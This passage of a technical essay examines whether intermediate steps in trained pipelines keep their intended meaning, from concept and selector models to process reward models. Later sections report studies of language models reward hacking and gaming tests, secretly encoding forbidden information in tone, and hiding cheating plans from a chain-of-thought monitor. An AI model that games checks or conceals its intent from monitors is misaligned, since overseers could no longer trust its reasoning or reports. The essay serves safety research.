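The most accurate network had the least meaningful modules. Its "count" module received image features as well as the probabilities from "find", so it could bypass "find" and do much of the finding itself. In one example, it returned the right count, three, although "find" had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities. Removing the image features more than doubled the F1 score but lowered accuracy by two or three points.

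Information also entered through the words. The language network's representation of a word reflects the words around it, so "car" in "red car" may already include "red". "Find" can then mark just the red cars, which makes "filter" redundant. In one case "find[llamas]" marked none of the llamas, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and these llamas were not eating. Hiding the words that a module was not supposed to use raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy.

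Labels for the intermediate steps helped without lowering accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained the "find" and "filter" modules on a different dataset with both a step loss and a task loss, then trained the whole network on the main task with the task loss alone. The modules kept some of their labelled meaning through this second phase. The study didn't test a schedule that froze the pretrained modules, so it doesn't show how much meaning the second phase erased.

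For questions about written passages, they kept a step loss throughout, using automatically generated labels for the modules that pick out numbers and dates. The modules' average error, a form of cross-entropy, fell from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The error of "find", which had no labels of its own, fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

Two changes to the set of modules had effects also seen in concept models. In networks that had to learn their own programs, adding a module that answers directly from the passage raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the modules' error from 6.9 to 9.5. Leaving out the sorting and comparing modules also made the remaining modules less faithful, with an error of 8.4. Without a module that picks the longest touchdown, "find" has to pick it, much as a concept has to do some of the second stage's work when that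 stage is too simple.

Like step accuracy in a concept model, these scores can't rule out a code in the probabilities.

More faithful modules sometimes generalised better. When the researchers trained a text network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, module supervision raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. The image experiments showed no such benefit, and the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

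### Selecting the evidence, then answering

In another kind of pipeline, a selector picks out part of the input and a predictor answers from that part alone. Users can then read the selected part as the reason for the answer. Engineers usually train both networks jointly on the answer, with a limit on how much the selector may keep. The selection has no label, so it isn't strictly a supervised step, but it has an intended meaning, which is that the predictor answers from the content of the selected part.

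The predictor can also infer the answer from which words the selector keeps. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that keeps only the first word when the answer is "no" and only the last word when it is "yes". The predictor can then be right every time by checking only the word's position.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found such a code in networks that classify handwritten digits. L2X, a jointly trained method, reached 96.0% accuracy while passing on a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The pixel's position can identify the digit even though its brightness reveals little, because a choice among 784 pixels can carry up to 9.6 bits and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

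To detect codes like this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. The evaluator learns what pixels reveal about digits but never trains on a selector's choices, so it can't learn to decode them. They also built REAL-X, a method that trains its predictor on random selections in the same way and trains the selector to help that predictor.

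| Method | What the predictor trains on | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | The selector's choices | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | The selector's choices | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | The selector's choices | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is trained jointly but otherwise copies REAL-X's optimisation, so these two methods come closest to a controlled comparison of schedules. When the evaluator replaced each method's own predictor, BASE-X lost 36 points, while REAL-X, which is trained separately, lost 7.

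The comparison favours REAL-X in two ways. Its selector trained with a predictor that learned in exactly the same way as the evaluator, so the selector was in effect optimised for the evaluation. Jethani and colleagues also tuned each method separately, and the resulting penalty per pixel was half as large for REAL-X as for BASE-X, which may have let REAL-X keep more pixels. A test on chest x-rays avoids the first problem by using two radiologists as judges. They ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29.

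REAL-X's predictor resembles an independently trained second stage, but its selector still receives the task loss through the predictor. A concept model trained this way could easily learn to pass a code through its concepts. But a selector can only show or hide pixels, and training hasn't rewarded the predictor for treating the pattern of hidden pixels as a clue. The selector can still choose one-sidedly. If a smudged digit looks partly like a 4 and partly like a 9, the selector can show only the pixels that favour the 9, which will mislead the evaluator too.

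Joint training can also make a selector leave out an important input, so people who read the selection don't learn that it mattered. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death if the troponin level is abnormal, and a chest x-ray may be the best guide if it is normal. A jointly trained selector can leave out troponin and show the predictor only the scan or only the x-ray, because the predictor can infer the troponin level from which one it receives.

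They tested this with artificial data in which the sign of one number decided which of the other numbers determined the answer. REAL-X always selected the deciding number, while the joint methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to any feature that switches the answer from one rule to another. It shows that the selection with the lowest joint loss is not the one these methods are meant to find, so better optimisation would not solve the problem.

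The evidence of codes in text is less direct. In an experiment with beer reviews, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* limited a joint selector to three short pieces covering a fifth of the words. The selector tended to keep colour words such as "yellow", perhaps using some colours for good reviews and others for bad ones. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% from the full text. A beer's colour could be real evidence about its appearance, so this doesn't prove the selector used a code.

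The study's remedy is to add a third network that predicts the answer from the words the selector left out, and to penalise the selector when that network succeeds. If the selector is using a code, the informative words tend to be among those left out. This was clear in a version where the selector received a predicted answer along with the text, which makes a code easy to learn. Without the penalty, the selected words gave 87.0% accuracy and the leftover words 85.8%. With the penalty, the figures were 85.3% and 73.6%. Chance was about 50%, so the leftover words still contained a good deal of evidence, though some is to be expected because reviews often repeat themselves and a short selection can't include every clue.

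### Getting stuck on the wrong passage

Joint training can also fail without any hidden information. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how a selector and a predictor can hold each other to a poor choice. In its example, a text has two sentences, of which the first is more informative. The losses are:

| | Predictor suited to sentence 1 | Predictor suited to sentence 2 |
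|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training has reached the bottom right corner, with a loss of 2. If the selector now picks sentence 1 with probability π, the loss becomes

10π + 2(1 − π) = 2 + 8π

which rises as soon as the selector tries the better sentence. Switching to the other predictor doesn't pay until π exceeds two thirds, when the loss is already 7.3. Gradual training would have to climb that far before it could descend to 1. The same thing happens in general, because the loss is a straight line in π for each fixed predictor, and the lowest of several straight lines forms a curve that bulges upward between its ends.

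The study induced this failure in beer reviews by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of the first sentence. The mark matched the rating 80% of the time. The model had to predict the rating for palate, which reviewers almost never discuss in the first sentence. The joint model still selected the first sentence in every test review and reached 82.0% accuracy. This selection was bad but not dishonest, because the predictor probably did rely on the punctuation in that sentence, where a reader could see it.

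Researchers have tried several ways to weaken this hold. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) lists a method that gives the two networks different learning rates. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, train them separately with a genetic search and report better results than several competing methods.

### Training the selector and predictor separately

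*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a method that trains its stages sequentially. The first stage trains a classifier on the full text and uses it to score each word's importance. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words or passage, and a new classifier learns to answer from those words alone.

With 30% of the words in each film review, FRESH reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best joint model and 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. It also outperformed the joint models on three of the other four datasets and performed about as well as they did on the fourth.

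FRESH guarantees that the final classifier uses only the selected text, but not that it uses the text for its content. The importance scores come from a network trained on the answers, so task information shapes the selection even though the stages never train together. The final classifier trains on those selections and could learn to rely on a pattern in them instead of their content. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) reports an argument by Jacovi and Goldberg that any selector able to represent the answer well can cause this kind of failure. That would include FRESH. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show why it selected a particular passage.

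The FRESH paper reports no test for codes, but its study of human readers offers some evidence. People who have never trained with the selector can't know its code, so they can serve as separate evaluators. Readers judged film reviews correctly 92% of the time from FRESH's passages and 88% of the time from the joint model's. The models' own F1 scores on such passages were 0.94 and 0.83. Codes therefore seem to have contributed little to either model's performance on this task. The task was easy, though, since readers were right 84% of the time even with passages chosen at random.

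### Wrong meanings without a side channel

Some systems replace the learned second stage with fixed logical rules. A neural network reads symbols from the input, such as handwritten digits, and a program applies the rules to them. Engineers often train the network only on whether the final answer is right, hoping the rules will force it to read the symbols correctly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where this doesn't work, which it calls reasoning shortcuts. The network gets the answers right using symbols that don't have their intended meaning, and this solution scores as well on the training objective as the intended one.

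The smallest example uses two bits and the rule "exclusive or" (XOR), which returns 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, all its answers are still right, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

| True bits | Predicted bits | Correct answer | Model's answer | Answer after correcting only the first bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
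| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answers are 100% accurate and the bits are 0% accurate, but the scores for conditional leakage, task leakage and leakage between concepts are all zero. Each predicted bit is fully determined by its own true bit, so it can't contain any information that the true bit doesn't. These steps are dishonest only because they lack their labelled meaning.

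Intervening to correct both bits leaves every answer right, so the model passes the full-correction test, but correcting only one makes every answer wrong. The error also appears if engineers reuse the network with another rule, such as "and", which returns 1 only when both bits are 1. The flipped bits then give the wrong answer whenever the correct bits are both 0 or both 1.

Leakage becomes possible again if the network reads both bits together. It could then output the answer as the first bit and 0 as the second, and the rule would always return the right answer. The first output bit would contain one bit of information about the answer, whereas the true first bit contains none. Using a separate network for each bit prevents this, since neither network reads both bits, but it still allows both output bits to flip.

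*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) observed wrong bits in practice when DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with logic programs, learned a shortcut on a three-bit task. Flipping any two bits preserves the answer, but flipping all three reverses it. Sharing one network across the positions would rule out these particular shortcuts, because a network that reads every bit the same way can't flip just two.

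*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning changes to the symbols that leave every required answer the same. For instance, a network might swap 1 and 2. If the two digits only appear together in the training sums, as in 1 + 2 = 3, the network still gets the right answer. One example of 1 + 1 = 2 would reveal the swap, because the swapped digits add up to 4.

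Labels affect shortcuts and leakage differently. Leakage can lower the total loss at any λ, but flipping a bit cannot improve the answers, since the true bits already produce every correct answer. So with accurate labels, any λ above zero makes the true reading the best solution. For XOR, labels for the first bit alone are enough in principle, because once that bit is right, only the true second bit gives the right answer. If λ is very small, training could still get stuck near the flipped solution, because leaving it would require passing through a stage where the bits are uncertain and the answers are guesses.

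### Agents that act on concepts

Joint training with labelled steps has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents to play games in teams. Each agent first estimates facts about the game, such as where its teammate is and whether the soup is ready, and then chooses an action using only those estimates. The game's simulator supplies the true values. Training uses the usual joint objective, with a task loss based on the agent's rewards.

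In a game where two agents cook and deliver tomato soup, Grupen compared this joint objective with a version that blocked the reward gradient at the concept layer. The blocked version approximates sequential training, although both stages still learn at the same time. Agents trained either way earned about the same reward, which Grupen takes as a sign that the joint agents were not "hacking" their concepts.

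Equal reward is weak evidence that no hidden code is present, since the two joint models on 3dshapes were equally accurate but leaked very differently. If the labelled facts are enough to play the game well, a hidden code may be present without increasing the reward.

Grupen also ran the full-correction test, replacing all of the agents' estimates with true values. The reward fell slightly, which suggests that the estimates leaked a little information or that the true values were slightly unfamiliar inputs. The test used a different game, in which agents clean up pollution and collect apples. Grupen ran it only on jointly trained agents, not on those with the blocked gradient, so the experiments don't show whether blocking the gradient reduced leakage.

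The cooking agents relied heavily on their estimate of which way their teammate was facing, and their reward dropped when this estimate was replaced. To check whether unfamiliar inputs caused the drop, Grupen used replacement values typical of what the agents produced, and the reward still fell. So the agents probably did use the value, but this doesn't show that they used it only for direction. A teammate's direction is a plausible clue to what it will do next, and the value could also have carried other information about the teammate.

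Agents with λ up to 0.5 earned as much as ordinary agents, but rewards fell above 0.75 and, in every kitchen but the simplest, reached zero at values of 5 or more. A loss of leakage does not seem to explain the drop, because the first stage of the blocked version received no reward gradient and the agents still earned a normal reward in the kitchen where Grupen tested it. Grupen attributes the drop to the concept gradient overwhelming the reward gradient. Training also capped the size of each update, so a very large concept gradient may have left little room for improving the choice of actions.

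### Driving systems and chains of language models

Some driving systems combine staged and joint training. UniAD (2023) first trains the modules that track vehicles and map the road, then trains them jointly with the modules that forecast movement and plan a path. The modules have labels in both phases. This schedule resembles training a concept model's concepts first and then the whole model jointly, which did not prevent leakage.

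UniAD's modules pass vectors to one another, and the system decodes labelled results, such as a car's position, from them. As in a concept embedding model, the vectors can carry other information, and scores for tracking, mapping and planning don't show whether the planner uses it. Correcting a decoded position would not show this either, because the planner doesn't receive that position. A better test would train a planner on true positions and compare it with one that receives the vectors, using the same frozen perception modules for both the staged and the joint schedule.

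Developers also chain language models together. One model might write a search query, another choose among the documents it returns, and a third write the answer, with all three trained on whether the answer is right. The passage selectors are the nearest precedent, since they too pass on text that has an intended meaning but no label. A similar test for these chains would be to give the chosen documents to a separately trained model and measure how much accuracy falls. But none of the selector experiments used such a chain, so they don't establish how independent, sequential and joint training would compare in one.

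## Does rewarding each reasoning step keep a language model's reasoning honest?

When a language model writes out its reasoning in plain words, annotators can mark each step of its solution as correct or incorrect. Developers then train a second language model to predict these marks, so that it can score new solutions step by step. The second model is called a process reward model, and the model that writes the solutions is called the generator.

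A high score means the scorer rated a line as correct, not that the line is honest. A correct line may have no influence on the answer, or its wording may carry information that a reader would miss.

### From step labels to scores

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their scorer reads the problem and the solution so far, and after each line it outputs a probability rₜ that line t is correct. If cₜ is 1 for a correct line and 0 for an incorrect one, the training loss is

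L = −Σₜ [ cₜ log rₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

The labels cover steps only up to the first mistake. They indicate whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether it helps reach the solution, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A step that only restates the problem can therefore receive the highest score.

Developers can use the scorer to pick the highest-scoring of many finished solutions from the generator. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its lines were correct. Picking solutions this way doesn't change the generator. Developers can also use the scores as rewards while training the generator, and only this second use teaches it to write lines that score well.

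### Imitation, frozen scorers and updated scorers

In the simplest schedule, developers use no scorer and train the generator to imitate human solutions by predicting each line from the problem and the human-written lines before it. This resembles independent training of a concept model. The generator learns to write the answer only after correct human steps, so the loss on the answer cannot reward it for putting a code into its own steps. It also has a similar drawback, because in use the generator has to continue from its own lines, including any mistakes.

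In a second schedule, developers train a scorer, freeze it, and then train the generator by reinforcement learning, which makes text more likely if it receives a high reward. The scorer replaces the human labels, so it corresponds to the step loss in a concept model. Unlike a list of labels, which stays correct however the first stage changes, a scorer can score text incorrectly when that text is unlike its training data.

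Developers can also keep updating the scorer. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) alternates between retraining the scorer on the generator's latest attempts and updating the generator. Each update keeps the generator close to its previous version, because the scorer becomes less accurate if the generator's text changes too much.

When the reward also includes the final answer, the total looks like the objective for joint training of a concept model:

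R = R_answer + λ Σₜ rₜ

The analogy breaks down in how the reward reaches the steps. In a concept model, the gradient of the task loss passes through the second stage and indicates whether to raise or lower each concept value. In reinforcement learning, no gradient passes through the scorer. A typical update has the form

change in weights ∝ average of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, sₜ is step t, π is the probability the generator gave to that step, and Aₜ measures how much more reward followed than usual. The scorer affects only the number Aₜ. A useful code therefore has to turn up by chance in some solution before training can strengthen it. Once it does, training will strengthen it along with anything else that raises the reward.

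The step reward also constrains the text less than a concept label constrains a number. Suppose a line has ten places where either of two words would be correct. The choice of words can carry ten bits, and a scorer that checks only correctness gives every version the same score. A code hidden in these choices therefore incurs no penalty at any λ, like one hidden in the unconstrained part of a concept embedding. The generator may not need a code, since it can usually still read the problem when it writes the answer.

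### Faulty reasoning behind correct answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared several training schedules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

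They also had people check the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was right. One model reached the correct number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day." In each row of the table, the generator wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the method in the second column chose one. The outcome scorer was trained only on whether final answers were right.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
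|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards for steps | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, imitation training and rewards for right answers led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but almost a fifth of the rewarded model's right answers came from faulty reasoning. Using a step scorer to choose among the imitation model's solutions reduced its share of faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 3.5%. Training that model further on step scores had no measurable effect on the reasoning. The 3.8% in the last row is the average of 0.5%, which counts only solutions where both raters saw a mistake, and 7.1%, which counts solutions where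 at least one did.

The outcome scorer did nearly as well as the step scorer, although it had no step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a faulty step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad reasoning is more likely to lead to a well-rated result in other domains.

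Their reinforcement learning was also limited. In each of at most five rounds, the system wrote 96 candidates for every step and kept the highest-scoring one, and the generator then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. They kept the scorer fixed when starting from an imitation model, because retraining it had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. This is weak evidence about longer training, which gives a generator more opportunity to find the scorer's mistakes.

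Lightman and colleagues did not train their generator with reinforcement learning. They used a step scorer to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, and the chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. They graded only the final answers of the chosen solutions. The results are good evidence that step scores help find right answers, but they don't show whether steps stay honest when a generator trains on those scores.

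### High scores for useless steps

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, while developing the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek also found that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that training raises the reward in ways the designers did not want. The company would then have had to keep retraining the scorer. It did keep a reward for language consistency, which made the output more readable but slightly lowered performance.

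Step scores can reward useless text. Suppose a scorer gives 0.97 to every line of a sound ten-line solution and 0.99 to an empty remark such as "Let's think carefully", which contains nothing that could be wrong. The total score depends on how the developers combine the step scores.

| Text | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-line solution | 9.7 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Twenty empty remarks | 19.8 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
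| One empty remark | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The solution never gets the highest overall score. Adding the step scores favours many empty remarks, multiplying them favours a single one, and taking the minimum gives the same score however many there are. This matters little when a scorer chooses among ordinary attempts to solve a problem, because few of them will consist of empty remarks, but in training the generator can learn to write only such remarks.

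Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Stop Summation*. They trained a scorer on Lightman and colleagues' labels, froze it, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25. The scorer scored lines that planned a solution highly, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing lets the scorer's errors accumulate.

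PURE replaces the sum of step rewards with an approximation of their minimum, so the worst step determines the value of the solution. This kept training stable for much longer, but at around training step 270 the step rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. In this kind of failure, the model writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it rates such a response before there is any sign that no solution will follow.

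PURE worked better when Cheng and colleagues also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the training problems. The average score on five benchmarks was 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for rewarding right answers alone. Almost all of this gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average difference on the other four was less than one percentage point. The clearer benefit was speed, since training with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

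Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with step scores as the only reward. They tried two published scorers. With Qwen's, which looks for the first error, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model's entire response to each problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." With Skywork's, which estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

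The model trained with the Skywork scorer wrote elaborate text, so Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it was rewarded for its reasoning or its style. They rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had barely improved.

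Rephrasing a reasoning step resembles an intervention on a concept, because it keeps the step's stated meaning but removes other information the wording may carry. Here, it showed what the scorer responded to. A researcher could also use it to look for codes in the reasoning, by having the generator continue from rephrased steps and checking whether its answer changes.

The experiment was a hard test for step rewards because the small model could solve almost none of the problems at the start, which left little good reasoning for training to strengthen. The failures also differ from leakage, since an empty remark hides nothing and any reader can see that it does not support an answer.

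Reward hacking is more severe with some scorers than with others. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two scorers on the same solutions, one with the human step labels and one without any labels. The unlabelled scorer learned from a language model's estimates of where the first mistake was in each solution, and the language model made these estimates for several solutions at a time. The researchers then used each scorer to train other models with PURE.

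Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with the labelled scorer, but ran to the end with the unlabelled one without any sign of hacking. A smaller model from the same family became about four points more accurate with the unlabelled scorer than with rewards for right answers. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both scorers. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference, and they checked only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Their results contradict the view that hacking always occurs when step scores are the only reward, but don't show that the reasoning steps were honest in the runs where no hacking appeared.

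*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a scorer by its effect on the model they train with it. These results support that advice, since a scorer can rank finished solutions well and still fail as a reward. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against relying on step scores as the main reward and uses a verifier to gate them.

The same problem can appear when the steps are not mathematical. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to people's. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the step reward rose as the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition, which addresses that particular failure.

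Continually updating the scorer may help it keep up with the generator, but the source of the updates matters. In PRIME, a method from Cui (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, the scorer learns during training from whether final answers are right. It gives a whole solution y the score

score(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π_φ is the probability that the scorer, itself a language model, gives to the text, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of its words' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and each step receives its own share of the score. Training pushes the total to match the outcome, but no human label specifies what each step's share should be.

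Cui reports that PRIME improved on the starting model by an average of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks, which is evidence that dividing an outcome reward among steps can raise accuracy. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes the kind of scorer PRIME uses, found that adding step labels brought no further improvement. In the terms used for concept models, PRIME's weight on human step labels is zero, so it provides no separate pressure to keep the steps meaningful.

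### Blocking credit from later outcomes

The nearest counterpart to a blocked task gradient is MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, begin from the way ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that come after it. At step i, training seeks to maximise

rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is at most 1 and may discount later rewards. MONA replaces this with

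rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

The approval comes from an overseer, who can reward a step for seeming likely to help later, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens later. A step can then be rewarded for looking useful to the overseer, but not for setting up a later success that the overseer didn't foresee.

One of their experiments resembles a concept bottleneck made of text. A language model first rewrites a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewrite. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality determines the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matches the correct decision 70% of the time. The model can therefore get more reward if the rewrite secretly encodes nationality.

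Ordinary reinforcement learning produced such a code. The decisions became more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Performance fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, so the decisions depended on it. The code was in the tone of the rewrite, which described a Welsh applicant who should have been accepted as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but described the same income and expenses as "leaving very little disposable income" for an otherwise identical English applicant.

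These summaries leak information, just as a "red wing" value does when it is 0.99 or 0.90 depending on the tail. A scorer that checked each sentence for accuracy might find few errors in either version.

With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but the reward for the decision did not count toward the rewrite. Its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality, and changing the nationality made almost no difference to them. The decision step could still have learned to use accidental hints in the rewrite, as the second stage does in sequential training, but there was little sign of this in the test.

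In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still encoded nationality without mentioning it. They think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The accident helps separate the effects of the two rewards, because the code appeared without the penalty, whereas blocking credit from the decision prevented it.

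They also tried rewarding each rewrite if a frozen copy of the decision model made the right decision from it. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy already responded to positive and negative wording. This setup is the text version of freezing the second stage of a concept model and retraining the first on the task. The result confirms, in this setting, that freezing the later stage does not protect the earlier one if the task reward still reaches it.

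The result gives reason to distrust step labels derived from outcomes. Gadetsky and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by its potential to lead to a correct final answer, estimated by having a model continue from that step. If those continuations can use a code, the label will reward the code. A process reward protects the steps from the task reward only if the judgement of each step doesn't depend on later outcomes.

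By that standard, Uesato and colleagues used something close to MONA in 2022. When they trained on step scores, they treated each step as a separate episode and chose it for its own score. Human annotators supplied the foresight by marking steps that made the right answer unreachable. But Uesato and colleagues did not fully separate training from outcomes, because they initialised the step scorer from an outcome scorer and chose the best round of training by its final answers.

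In another MONA experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write valid tests that were too easy, then code that passed them without solving the task. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The model can also earn reward by misleading the overseer about the current step. The same network writes both the rewrite and the decision, so training on the decision can still affect the rewrite through shared weights. Blocking later credit also prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

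The language-model experiments each had just two steps. Applying the method to every line of a long chain of thought would require an overseer who could judge each line without using the final answer. That overseer would face the same difficulty DeepSeek had in deciding what counts as a good step.

### Penalties on what the reasoning says

Developers can reward a model's reasoning steps for being correct. They can also penalise reasoning for what it mentions, such as a plan to cheat. The model can avoid this penalty by dropping the plan or by carrying it out without writing it down.

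OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that had to repair software until it passed a set of tests. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the program skip every test, and its reasoning often made this explicit with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second language model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and flagged such cases. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this monitoring can be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o is the weaker model.

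OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less often and completed more tasks properly than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one case, the model discussed possible causes of a bug in its reasoning, then edited a test so that it would always pass.

An invented example shows why both effects can occur. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, honest work passes 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and the penalty for mentioning a cheat is 0.8. Honest work then earns 0.4 on average and open cheating earns 0.2, so the penalty makes honest work better than open cheating. But cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. The behaviour that training strengthens depends partly on which behaviours the model happens to try.

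OpenAI describes the result as the model learning to hide its intent. This differs from leakage, in which a step contains information that its label omits. Here, the reasoning no longer contained the plan that the monitor was meant to detect. Either fault would mislead a reader of the steps about what led to the output.

OpenAI gave the monitor in this experiment only the reasoning, to study that kind of supervision by itself. A monitor that also had the code edits would have caught some of the cheating, so the experiment doesn't measure how much cheating would escape a complete system of checks. It shows that a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of good behaviour once training has penalised suspicious ones. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* and *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* also report that models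 conceal their reasoning when there is pressure on the reasoning text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that reasoning may not stay useful for monitoring under different training procedures.

OpenAI recommended against applying strong training pressure directly to the reasoning of its most capable models, and advised extreme caution even with light pressure. Unrestricted reasoning may contain text that a company does not want users to see, so OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarize it for users. The original reasoning can then remain free of penalties on its content. A penalty computed only on the output is different because it does not score the reasoning directly.

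## Does rewarding only the final output leave the reasoning untouched?

If penalties on a model's reasoning teach it to leave things out, developers could stop scoring the reasoning. They would reward right answers, penalise bad outputs, and use the chain of thought only for monitoring. Training would then no longer directly reward reasoning that looks good.

Concept models give a reason to doubt that rewarding only the final output leaves the reasoning untouched. Leaving the reasoning unscored is like joint training with the concept weight λ set to zero, where only the task loss shapes the steps.

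### How the reward reaches the reasoning

Suppose a model receives a prompt x, writes reasoning z, and then writes an output o. The probability of the whole response is p(z | x) × p(o | x, z), so its logarithm is a sum of two parts. If the reward R(o) depends only on the output, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in the direction

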